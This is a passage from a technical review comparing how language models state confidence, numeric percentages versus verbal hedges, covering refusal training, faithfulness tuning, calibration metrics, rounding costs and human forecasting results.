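The order is debatable. Many people would take "I'm not completely sure" as mild doubt about an answer that is probably right, and would rank it above having no strong feelings either way.

Yang and colleagues scored the models on how well they refuse. Prudence is the percentage of refusals among the questions that neither the original nor the trained model answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is the percentage of the original model's correct answers that the trained model replaces with a refusal. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (100 − over-conservativeness), so a model that never refuses scores 50.

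| | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| Trained to refuse, no stated confidence | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
| With numeric confidence | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 69.80 |
| With verbal confidence | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
| All ten answers, no stated confidence | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

The two formats have nearly the same honesty score, and both are over five points better than training on refusals alone. But the score doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. If the verbal model wrote "I'm absolutely certain that" before every answer, its honesty score would be the same as long as it refused the same questions. The version in the last row of the table, trained on all ten answers to each question with the wrong ones replaced by refusals, got the highest honesty score without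 stating any confidence. Yang and colleagues say that calibrating the stated confidence is outside the scope of their work. Their result shows that numbers and hedges are about equally useful for teaching refusal, but either format could still be badly calibrated.

The difference in accuracy is larger, at 3.5 points in favour of the verbal version. The test had 9,960 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap, although a second training run might have given a different result. About 1.3 points of the gap come from the numeric model refusing more questions that the original model had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may help accuracy by giving the model more computation before it answers, or by reducing the harm from training on facts it barely knows. Both explanations should also apply to the numeric version, but that version was less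 accurate than the model trained with no stated confidence.

The two versions also differ in ways other than their use of numbers or words. The numeric opening is a long sentence separate from the answer, while the verbal openings run straight into it. The numeric labels come in steps of 10%, and the verbal ones have five levels. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy.

On other questions, the differences don't form a clear pattern. Yang and colleagues tested the models on unambiguous questions people had typed into Google, on questions about scientific papers from 2023 that the model couldn't know, and on easy questions the model had written itself.

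| | Numeric | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, unambiguous questions | 67.54 | 68.74 |
| Accuracy, unambiguous questions | 47.02 | 49.54 |
| Refusals on unknowable questions | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| Refusals on easy questions | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy on easy questions | 96.0% | 96.8% |

The numeric model refused more often on both the unknowable and the easy questions, so it was more cautious there but not clearly better at telling the two apart. On the unambiguous questions, the verbal model was more cautious. Yang and colleagues also tested models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and three other model families, but only with the verbal version, so they compared the formats on only one model.

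### Matching the model's own consistency

Eikema and colleagues compared formats on faithfulness instead of calibration. They call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and it creates training answers in five steps:

1. The model samples an answer to a question.
2. The method splits the answer into separate claims.
3. It estimates the confidence in each claim from the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it.
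4. It looks up a hedge for this confidence in the phrase map and adds it to the claim. A second language model weaves it in, or a template appends a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. It joins the hedged claims into a new answer.

The method repeats this for ten sampled answers to each question. Suppose seven of the ten give 1973 as the year the Sydney Opera House opened and three give 1971. Each 1973 answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and its hedge is "likely". Each 1971 answer agrees with two of the other nine, so its hedge is "unlikely". The model trains on all ten, so it learns to hedge its rarer answers too, but it should still give 1973 and 1971 in about the same proportions. The method needs no answer key. Eikema and colleagues skipped the second step because at least 98% of the answers contained a single claim.

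The researchers trained on 5,654 questions from PopQA and tested on 932 others. They measured faithfulness much as Yona and colleagues did, using GPT-5 as the judge and giving equal weight to each of ten ranges of the model's own confidence. These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
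| Untrained, told to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, numeric | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The numeric version has the highest score on all three datasets, but its confidence comes from a regression head, a small network that Eikema and colleagues attached to the language model, and not from text the model writes. The head takes the model's internal representation of the question and answer and outputs a confidence. It trains on the squared difference between this output and the label, while the hedged versions train on the token loss. The result therefore doesn't show how well OLMo would do if it had to write a confidence such as "72%".

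The lead is also small. Eikema and colleagues trained another model with a different set of nine phrases, including "doubtful", "maybe", "good chance" and "definite". It scored 0.80 on PopQA, only 0.01 behind the numeric version. Sampling the woven answers in different ways gave scores from 0.76 to 0.80. They also note that the numeric version may benefit from skipping the step in which GPT-5 judges how certain the answer sounds. They conclude only that neither form is much harder to learn and that neither generalises less well.

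The differences look even less important because a model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 0.75, since it would be off by about 0.25 on average across the ten ranges. The appended hedges score lower than that on all three datasets, and the woven ones score at most 0.03 higher. The hedges may still be informative, since they vary a lot from answer to answer. But on this measure, a model that stays near the middle scores almost as well as one that tries to express different confidence in different answers.

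The numeric version did stay nearer the middle of the confidence scale. The table shows the phrase map and how often each version used each level on the 932 PopQA questions.

| Phrase | Confidence | Woven | Appended | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0–0.10 | 33.9% | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Almost impossible | 0.10–0.20 | 20.3% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Unlikely | 0.20–0.30 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 23.1% |
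| Somewhat doubtful | 0.30–0.40 | 15.9% | 15.1% | 21.8% |
| Possible | 0.40–0.55 | 7.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Likely | 0.55–0.70 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Quite likely | 0.70–0.80 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Very likely | 0.80–0.90 | 7.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Certain | 0.90–1.00 | 1.8% | 7.9% | 0% |

The numeric version never stated a confidence above 0.80. This follows naturally from training on squared error, because an in-between number is the safest output for an answer that could deserve either 0.9 or 0.3. The numeric version rarely made large mistakes, with only 8 of its 932 answers having a faithfulness below 0.5, compared with 50 for the woven hedges and 196 for the appended ones. But it was less faithful than the untrained model on 120 answers, compared with 94 for woven and 78 for appended. The untrained model almost always sounds sure, so these are mostly cases where the model was consistent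 and the numeric version understated its confidence. The hedged versions would be more useful for finding the few answers the model is sure of, if they hedge the right answers.

Woven hedges were more faithful than appended ones on all three models in the study, by 0.05 to 0.12. But Chaudhry and colleagues found that a phrase after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. The studies measure different things, so both may be right. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven hedges are easier to learn because they sound more natural. Another possible reason for their higher faithfulness is that GPT-5 has trouble with flat claims followed by "It is impossible." About 72% of the appended answers with low faithfulness had one of the two lowest hedges, compared with 48% of all appended answers.

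The woven version has a problem that the score doesn't capture. More than half of its PopQA answers were statements that something was "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, one sampled answer to the question of who directed the film *Two of Us* was that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell did. The hedge is faithful, since the model rarely gives that name, but it's a strange reply to the question.

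These scores also don't measure calibration. Eikema and colleagues rely on the model's earlier training for correctness, and they don't report for any of the formats whether "quite likely" answers were right 75% of the time.

### Trained hedges and untrained numbers

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured calibration and trained on natural hedges, but did not train a numeric version. To build a better phrase map, they had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from "I'm positive that" to an outright refusal. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

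Some ratings were careless, such as scores of 100 for refusals, which the instructions said to rate 0. Tao, Yeh and colleagues identified workers who followed this instruction, calculated the average and standard deviation of their ratings for each level, and dropped all ratings more than one standard deviation from the average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

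Dropping three-quarters of the ratings must have removed honest disagreement along with the mistakes, so people seem to agree about these sentences more than they do. The remaining sentences are also unbalanced, with 988 from the "moderate" level and only 64 from "high".

The researchers used other rated sentences to train a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to predict the rating of a whole sentence. The model works as a learned phrase map that can handle wordings that aren't on any list. Its typical error on the 1,622 sentences was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 points when the prompt asked directly how confident a sentence sounded, and about 17 with the prompt that Yona and colleagues used for decisiveness. The learned map also takes about a second to score a dataset that takes GPT-5 over ten minutes. However, the learned map had an advantage in this test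 because its training ratings came from the same survey.

They first used this map to compare prompted hedges with prompted numbers in ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and in three of those models on Natural Questions and PopQA as well. Hedges had the lower ECE in 13 of the 16 cases, but numbers had the higher AUROC in ten cases and hedges in five, with one tie. The results varied widely by model. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.818 with hedges and 0.492 with numbers, while GPT-5 had 0.528 with hedges and 0.723 with numbers.

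So prompted hedges were usually better calibrated, but numbers more often did better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 80-model comparison had favoured hedges on both measures. Before either study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that prompted numbers did as well as or better than words in GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that time. Prompting results evidently depend on the models, the prompts and how hedges are scored, and they are a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning.

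Tao, Yeh and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each of the 200 questions ten times, and used the consistency of its answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. They then trained Qwen with the token loss on the 40 sentences that the four large models had written for each question at its assigned level, 8,000 pairs in total.

A weakness of this procedure is that it attaches Qwen's confidence in its own answers to the correct answer, which Qwen may never have produced. The label describes how consistent Qwen's own answers are, and those are mostly wrong on SimpleQA. But the prompt that produced the sentences gave the large models the correct answer and asked them to express it with different degrees of confidence. Training on unfamiliar answers can also reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the correct answers to trivia questions, about a quarter of which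 it could hardly have known, its accuracy on easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%.

The trained Qwen model was then tested with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention uncertainty.

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | Natural Questions: ECE | Natural Questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a number | 0.807 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.569 |
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
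| Untrained, told to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Trained on hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On Natural Questions, training on hedges gave the best result by a wide margin. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, the trained model was better calibrated than the untrained model given the same prompt, but worse than the untrained model instructed to hedge. Its ECE of 0.755 means that it still sounded sure of answers that were almost always wrong.

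The trained hedges had lower ECE than the untrained numbers on both datasets. This is weak evidence about which format is better, because training improves numbers too, as Li and colleagues found with all three of their models. Trained numbers would probably be much harder to beat than prompted ones.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these four studies trains one model to write both percentages and real hedges, using the same labels and loss, and then measures the calibration of each. GPT-3 wrote names instead of hedges. The Llama 2 study came closest in its training, but it scored only refusals and accuracy.

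A developer could easily compare the formats by taking one set of sampled answers, giving each a confidence label, and writing two targets from each label, such as "Confidence: 72%" and "It is quite likely." Both would go after the answer, since position affects calibration, and both would use the token loss. A third version would round each percentage to the middle of the hedge's range, so 72% would become 75%. If the rounded percentages did as well as the hedges, any gap between exact percentages and hedges would come from the number of levels rather than the words. A fourth version could use arbitrary names for the same levels, as GPT-3 did, to test whether a word's ordinary meaning helps the model learn it.

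*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the training data fixed and changes only how the target expresses confidence, for example in steps of 0.01 or 0.05. This is the right kind of control, and it would also work for hedges.

An easier start would be to rescore the models from *Alignment for Honesty*, using the training materials that Yang and colleagues released. Both versions state a confidence before each answer, and AUROC depends only on the order of the five openings. A researcher could therefore compare how well numbers and hedges separate right answers from wrong ones without first assigning a probability to "I'm fairly confident". Measuring calibration would still require a probability for each opening.

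## How many levels of confidence can each format express?

A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, while the phrase maps developers have used in training mostly have five to nine levels. Models may also use only a few of the available levels. Either limit could produce a gap between trained numbers and trained hedges that isn't caused by the words themselves.

### What rounding costs on average

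If a model states confidence *p* for answers that are right a share *q* of the time, its expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² above the minimum. A hedge that stands for 75% therefore adds 0.0009 to the expected score when the answers are right 72% of the time.

A hedge covers a whole band of true rates. Say the band has width *w*, the answers spread evenly across it, and the model states the midpoint for all of them. The distance *x* between the true rate and the midpoint then runs evenly from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and the average extra cost is

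$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{w^2}{12}$$

Doubling the number of levels cuts this cost to a quarter.

| Equal levels | Width of each | Average extra Brier score | Extra at the edge of a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.0093 | 0.0278 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000008 | 0.000025 |

Having only five levels worsens the score by an average of just 0.0033, about 3% of the 0.103 that the best models scored on ConfidenceBench. Disagreement among readers about what a word means has a larger effect. In the University of Illinois survey, readings of "likely" varied enough to add 0.0128 to the score, nearly four times as much.

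Adding more phrases therefore helps little. Eikema and colleagues' nine-phrase map has bands of 10 or 15 points and would add a loss of 0.0011 on evenly spread answers. But interpretations of "likely" vary by about 11 points either way, so a reader may well take one phrase to mean the next one up or down.

### The top of the scale

The Brier score penalizes a five-point error equally everywhere on the scale, but five points matter much more near certainty. If "almost certain" covers 90–100%, it gives the same label to answers that are wrong one time in ten and answers that are wrong one time in a thousand. The logarithmic score, which Band and colleagues used as a reward, is sensitive to this difference.

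| True rate | Stated | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |

Suppose an editor prints an answer unchecked only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. This rule makes sense if printing a wrong answer does 49 times as much harm as printing a right one does good, because the expected good and harm are then equal at 98% (0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49). The editor has 1,000 answers whose true chances of being right are spread evenly from 90% to 100%.

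| What the editor sees | Printed | Right | Wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rate for each answer | 200 | 198 | 2 | 100 |
| "Almost certain" on all, prints none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Almost certain" on all, prints all | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | −1,500 |

With a single phrase, the editor either loses 198 correct answers or prints 50 wrong ones. Yet replacing the exact rates with that phrase raises the average Brier score by only 0.0008.

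Whole percentages have the same problem at slightly higher confidence. They have no value between 99% and 100%, although an answer that is wrong once in a hundred times is ten times as risky as one that is wrong once in a thousand. Users like the editor need extra levels at the top, either as decimals or as a phrase reserved for that range.

The confidence labels must also be precise enough to distinguish those levels. Many developers estimate a label by sampling ten answers and counting how many are right. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time will score ten out of ten in 35% of such tests, and so receive the same label as a question it never gets wrong. With 50 samples, that question gets a perfect score in only 0.5% of tests, but one that the model gets right 98% of the time still does so in 36%. Training directly on the Brier score, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this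 limit in principle, because the model can pool the outcomes of many similar questions.

### Do models use a hundred levels?

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini wrote "100" on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote "95" most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

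Dai and Wang then changed the scale, but the prompt always defined the lowest number as no confidence at all and the highest as absolute certainty. To compare scales, they converted all the numbers to a range from 0 to 1 and measured discrimination with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology. It compares how often right and wrong answers get confidence above a cutoff, such as 0.9. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones do, the two shares correspond to 0.84 and −0.52 standard deviations on a normal curve, and meta-d′ is the difference, about 1.37. A value of zero means that the confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right.

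The table shows the theoretical loss from rounding alongside averages calculated from the published results. The ECE column covers the original six models, and the meta-d′ column also includes Llama 3 8B, which Dai and Wang added to the meta-d′ test.

| Scale | Levels | Rounding cost in theory | Average meta-d′ | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.0033 | 1.34 | 0.142 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.0008 | 1.45 | 0.123 |
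| 0–20 | 21 | 0.0002 | 1.59 | 0.100 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.00003 | 1.49 | 0.123 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.000008 | 1.51 | 0.128 |

The 0–20 scale did best on both measures for every model. The models lost nothing by using it because its 21 values match the multiples of five from 0 to 100, and between 89% and 97% of the numbers they had written on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five. The reason for the gain is less clear. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering on multiples of five to how common round numbers are in the text that models learn from. On the 0–20 scale, a model that means 90% has to write "18", which it is no more used to writing than "17" or "19". Dai and Wang examined token probabilities in two models, LLaMA 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In these, multiples of five held 92–94% of the probability among the top candidates on the 0–100 scale and 67–70% on the 0–20 scale.

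Part of the gain may also come from where the measure's 0.9 cutoff falls on each scale. Only a 5 counts as high on the 0–5 scale and only a 10 on the 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale.

Dai and Wang also gave the models ranges with unusual endpoints. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models still wrote numbers near the top. A habitual "90" now meant 75%, because it lies three-quarters of the way from 60 to 100. Meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. Raising the bottom to 20 made little difference. On ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86, 69% to 83% of the numbers were still multiples of five, compared with about 20% if the models had used all values equally. The models had the most trouble with the range 3–38. Depending on the model, 9% to 21% of the numbers fell clearly outside it.

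Some of the published figures are odd enough that the study should be repeated. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K school maths problems, while *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives 94% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A fault in the prompt or the marking might explain the gap. For all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence score was also exactly four points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points lower again on TruthfulQA. Independent measurements rarely differ by such regular amounts. The clustering of scores is still well supported, since small models asked for a percentage also gave near-maximum answers over 90% of the time. However, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range on ConfidenceBench.

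The recommended 0–20 scale also jumps from 95% to 100% at the top, so the editor with the 98% rule could not use it.

Models behave similarly when they judge single words. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, had two open models from 2024, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, translate English into five languages and then rate their confidence in each word of the translation. In one version they asked for a number between 0 and 1, and in another for one of six ratings from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which they scored as 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. Human annotators had already marked the errors in the translations.

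The models could have written numbers like 0.73, but they wrote only multiples of 0.1. That gives at most eleven levels, compared with six for the ratings, and the models used them unevenly. About 97% of Aya's word scores were multiples of 0.2, so its numbers expressed little more than the six ratings could. Llama used the values in between, such as 0.3, about half the time, but it never wrote 0.5 and seldom wrote 0 or 1.

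The six ratings were better calibrated than the numbers. For words, Aya's average ECE was 0.12 with ratings and 0.26 with numbers, while Llama's was 0.09 with ratings and 0.24 with numbers. This is little evidence about the effect of the number of levels, because both models' confidence was generally too low for words that were mostly right, and a rating of "very certain" counted as 100%. Discrimination is a better test of whether extra levels carry information, and Llama discriminated better with numbers than with ratings.

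### Training a model to use more levels

Prompted models might cluster on a few confidence values only because nobody has trained them to do otherwise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tests this with reinforcement learning. Its baseline gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. Before training, three small models, including Qwen3-8B, put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence. Training lowered ECE, but the model still used only a few values, mostly high ones, and its discrimination did not improve during training. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of maths questions than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

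This happens because reinforcement learning gives the model feedback only on numbers it writes. The push towards each number is proportional to how often the model already writes it, so a number it never writes gets no push. For example, suppose a question has a true rate of 72% and a model can write only "95%" or "72%". If it writes "72%" one time in twenty, the push towards that number is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.0529 = 0.0025, where 0.0529 is the extra Brier score for writing "95%". If it writes the two numbers equally often, the push is 0.0132, about five times as strong.

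The paper's remedy is a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT, which comes before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a label halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the raw data, 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, which would have taught the model to use the two ends of the scale, so they kept 349 examples for each of 100 label values. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote roughly twice as many different numbers per question as it did without CalibSFT.

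They repeated the training with four versions of the target text, all written from the same labels. The table gives results after both stages.

| Format | Levels | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low", "medium", "high" | 3 | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| Whole number, 0–9 | 10 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
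| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Discrimination improved up to 21 levels but not beyond, which agrees with the 0–20 result. Calibration was less consistent, with the finest scale having the lowest ECE on maths and the ten-level scale having the lowest on other subjects. Rounding to steps of 0.05 moves a number by at most 0.025, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.035 gap in ECE on maths. Differences between training runs, or the way ECE groups answers, are more likely explanations.

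The three words did worst in every column, but the test was not quite fair to them. The researchers scored them as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, although the labels behind "high" ran from two-thirds to 1. A model limited to these words can never state more than 75% confidence, even on GSM8K, where it was right about 95% of the time. For labels spread evenly across the scale, using 0.25 and 0.75 instead of the midpoints of the outer bands raises the average squared rounding error from 0.0093 to 0.0139. The result shows that three levels are too few, but not how well nine well-chosen phrases would have done.

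### What rounding cost human forecasters

People who state probabilities as a hobby use more levels than most models do. The Good Judgment Project ran a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. About half of the probabilities that forecasters gave were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. The remaining quarter were not multiples of 5%, compared with 3% to 11% of the models' answers on Dai and Wang's 0–100 scale.

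Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether this precision made the forecasts more accurate in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 of the forecasts, on 380 questions, replaced each with the midpoint of a wider band, and calculated how much the Brier score rose. Seven bands match the vocabulary that US intelligence agencies recommend, three match "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", and two match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table shows the average increase per question. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers from each year.

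| | Brier score | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For forecasters as a whole, the loss from seven equal bands is close to the formula's prediction of 1/7² ÷ 12 = 0.0017, or 1.1% of their score. The formula fails for superforecasters because their forecasts were not spread evenly, and they were often nearly sure and right to be. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding it to the middle of the lowest band, about 7%, raises the score to 0.0051, about fifty times as much. A few questions like this inflate the average. On the median question, superforecasters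 lost 10.2% with seven equal bands and 54.7% with three.

The position of the bands mattered as much as their number. The official vocabulary has one phrase for chances of 95% and above and another for 5% and below, which leaves wider bands for "likely" and "unlikely". This made most forecasts slightly worse but cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. A developer who wants a phrase map with few levels should also make the top band narrow, if the model can identify which answers belong there.

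The forecasters wrote numbers and Friedman and colleagues rounded them, so these figures are calculated as if every reader took each phrase to mean the middle of its band. They don't include the loss from readers interpreting the same phrase differently.

Precision near certainty helped superforecasters more than forecasters overall. For forecasts of 86% or more, rounding to seven equal bands worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by an average of 85.8%, compared with 3.4% for all forecasters together. For all forecasters, rounding improved the Brier score on the median question by 0.5% and the logarithmic score by 7.5%, because many ordinary forecasters had been overconfident and rounding reduced that overconfidence.

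In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini's use of "100" was more like ordinary forecasters' than superforecasters'. Of the answers it marked 100%, 79% were right, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Rounding the confidence on those answers to 93%, the middle of the top band, would lower the score to 0.186. Replacing "100" with 79% would lower it to 0.166, without merging those answers with any others.

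## How much does the scoring method favour one format?

Replacing Gemini's "100" with 79% lowered its Brier score without changing its answers. Scorers make a similar replacement every time they score a hedge. They can put a percentage straight into the formula, but they must first convert "likely" to a number, using either a phrase map or a second language model as a judge.

The score therefore depends on both the model and the map that assigns a probability to each hedge. Miscalibration adds to the Brier score the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are right. A scorer who chooses a hedge's probability after seeing the results can reduce that gap to zero.

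### The same words under two maps

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues prompted five models from 2023 and earlier, without fine-tuning them to state confidence. The effect of the map is clearest in the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, which answered 1,000 questions from SciQ. One prompt asked for an answer and a probability between 0 and 1, and another asked for an answer and a phrase from a fixed list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".

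Tian and colleagues scored the phrases under two maps from phrases to probabilities. One used values from the University of Illinois survey. They fitted the other to the model's own results by splitting the questions into five parts. In each part, a phrase's value was the share of answers with that phrase that were right in the other four parts.

| gpt-3.5-turbo on SciQ | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Brier score after temperature scaling | Selective accuracy |
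|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.744 |
| Phrase, survey map | 0.166 | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.703 |
| Phrase, fitted map | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.220 | 0.674 |
| Number, with four guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.763 |

Phrases have a clearly lower ECE than the single number. But the two phrase rows describe the same output from the same model, and changing the map lowered the ECE by 0.102, more than the 0.068 reduction from switching from numbers to phrases under the survey map.

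The fitted map does so well because it makes a low ECE almost automatic. Suppose a model writes "highly likely" on 100 answers and gets 70 right. The survey map converts the phrase to 90%, which is 0.20 above the model's accuracy, while a map fitted to similar answers converts it to about 70%, which leaves almost no gap. A developer could do the same with numbers by finding that answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time and relabelling them. A model that wrote "likely" after every answer, or one that used GPT-3's five arbitrary names, would also have an ECE near zero under a fitted map.

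The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern. Ranking the answers by numbers worked better than ranking them by phrases, and the fitted map gave a worse ranking than the survey map. To calculate this column, Tian and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence, measured the accuracy of the most confident ones at every possible cut-off, and averaged the results. A higher score means a better ranking. A random ranking scores about the model's overall accuracy, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROC.

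That last result is odd because the fitted map only relabels the phrases, so the ranking can change only if phrases swap places or become tied. Rare phrases are the likely cause. A phrase that occurred only once in the fitting questions got a value of 0% or 100%, so one lucky answer could move it to the top of the ranking. The same drop appears on SciQ for all five models.

### Giving numbers a correction too

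Temperature scaling is a simple way to recalibrate numbers. It applies one exponent, β, to every stated probability *p*:

$$p' = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.5, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 70% becomes 60%, while 50% is unchanged. An exponent below 1 thus reduces a model's overconfidence by moving its stated probabilities toward 50%. Tian and colleagues chose β using a fifth of the questions and scored the rest.

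This adjustment shrank the ECE gap between numbers and the fitted phrases from 0.170 to 0.016, and the phrases under the survey map lost their lead. Numbers had the better Brier score.

Even 0.016 overstates what the words contribute, because temperature scaling adjusts a single value, whereas the fitted map adjusts one for every phrase. Isotonic regression, which Chaudhry and colleagues used to correct their training labels, would be a closer match to the map for correcting numbers. The extra scaling slightly raised the ECE of the fitted phrases, probably because Tian and colleagues had to hold back some of the map's fitting data to choose β.

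The prompt matters as much as the correction. In the last row, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the score used the most probable one. This brought the ECE of numbers to 0.065 without any fitting, level with the fitted phrases. Tian and colleagues didn't try a prompt with four guesses and a phrase for each. Their conclusion in favour of numbers is fair for the prompts they tested, but the raw ECE in the single-guess rows alone would support the opposite conclusion.

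Results for the other models were mixed. On SciQ, fitted phrases had a lower raw ECE than single numbers for all five. After temperature scaling, phrases under the survey map did better than numbers for GPT-4 and Claude 2 and worse for the other three.

Tian and colleagues also fitted and tested each map on the same dataset, which is the easiest case. The value of a hedge changes with the difficulty of the dataset, as the consistency-based values in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* also tended to do for most models. The exponent β has the same weakness, so a fair test would test both formats on a second dataset.

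### A judge that can see more than the hedge

In the 80-model comparison by Tao and colleagues, hedges did roughly 10% better than the next-best method on both ECE and AUROC. This comparison had a clear advantage over the 2023 study because each model gave both the number and the hedge in a single reply, so both formats were scored on the same answers.

The replies followed a strict template with a short explanation, the letter of the chosen option, and a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt told the model to hedge if it was unsure, but the answer line had room only for a letter, so a model that followed the template could hedge only in its explanation. Tao and colleagues then deleted the number and gave the rest of each reply to Llama 4 Maverick, which judged how certain the model sounded. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

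| | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, hedge | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base version | 27.5% | 0.711 | 0.321 | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 0.389 | 0.329 | 0.642 | 0.725 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

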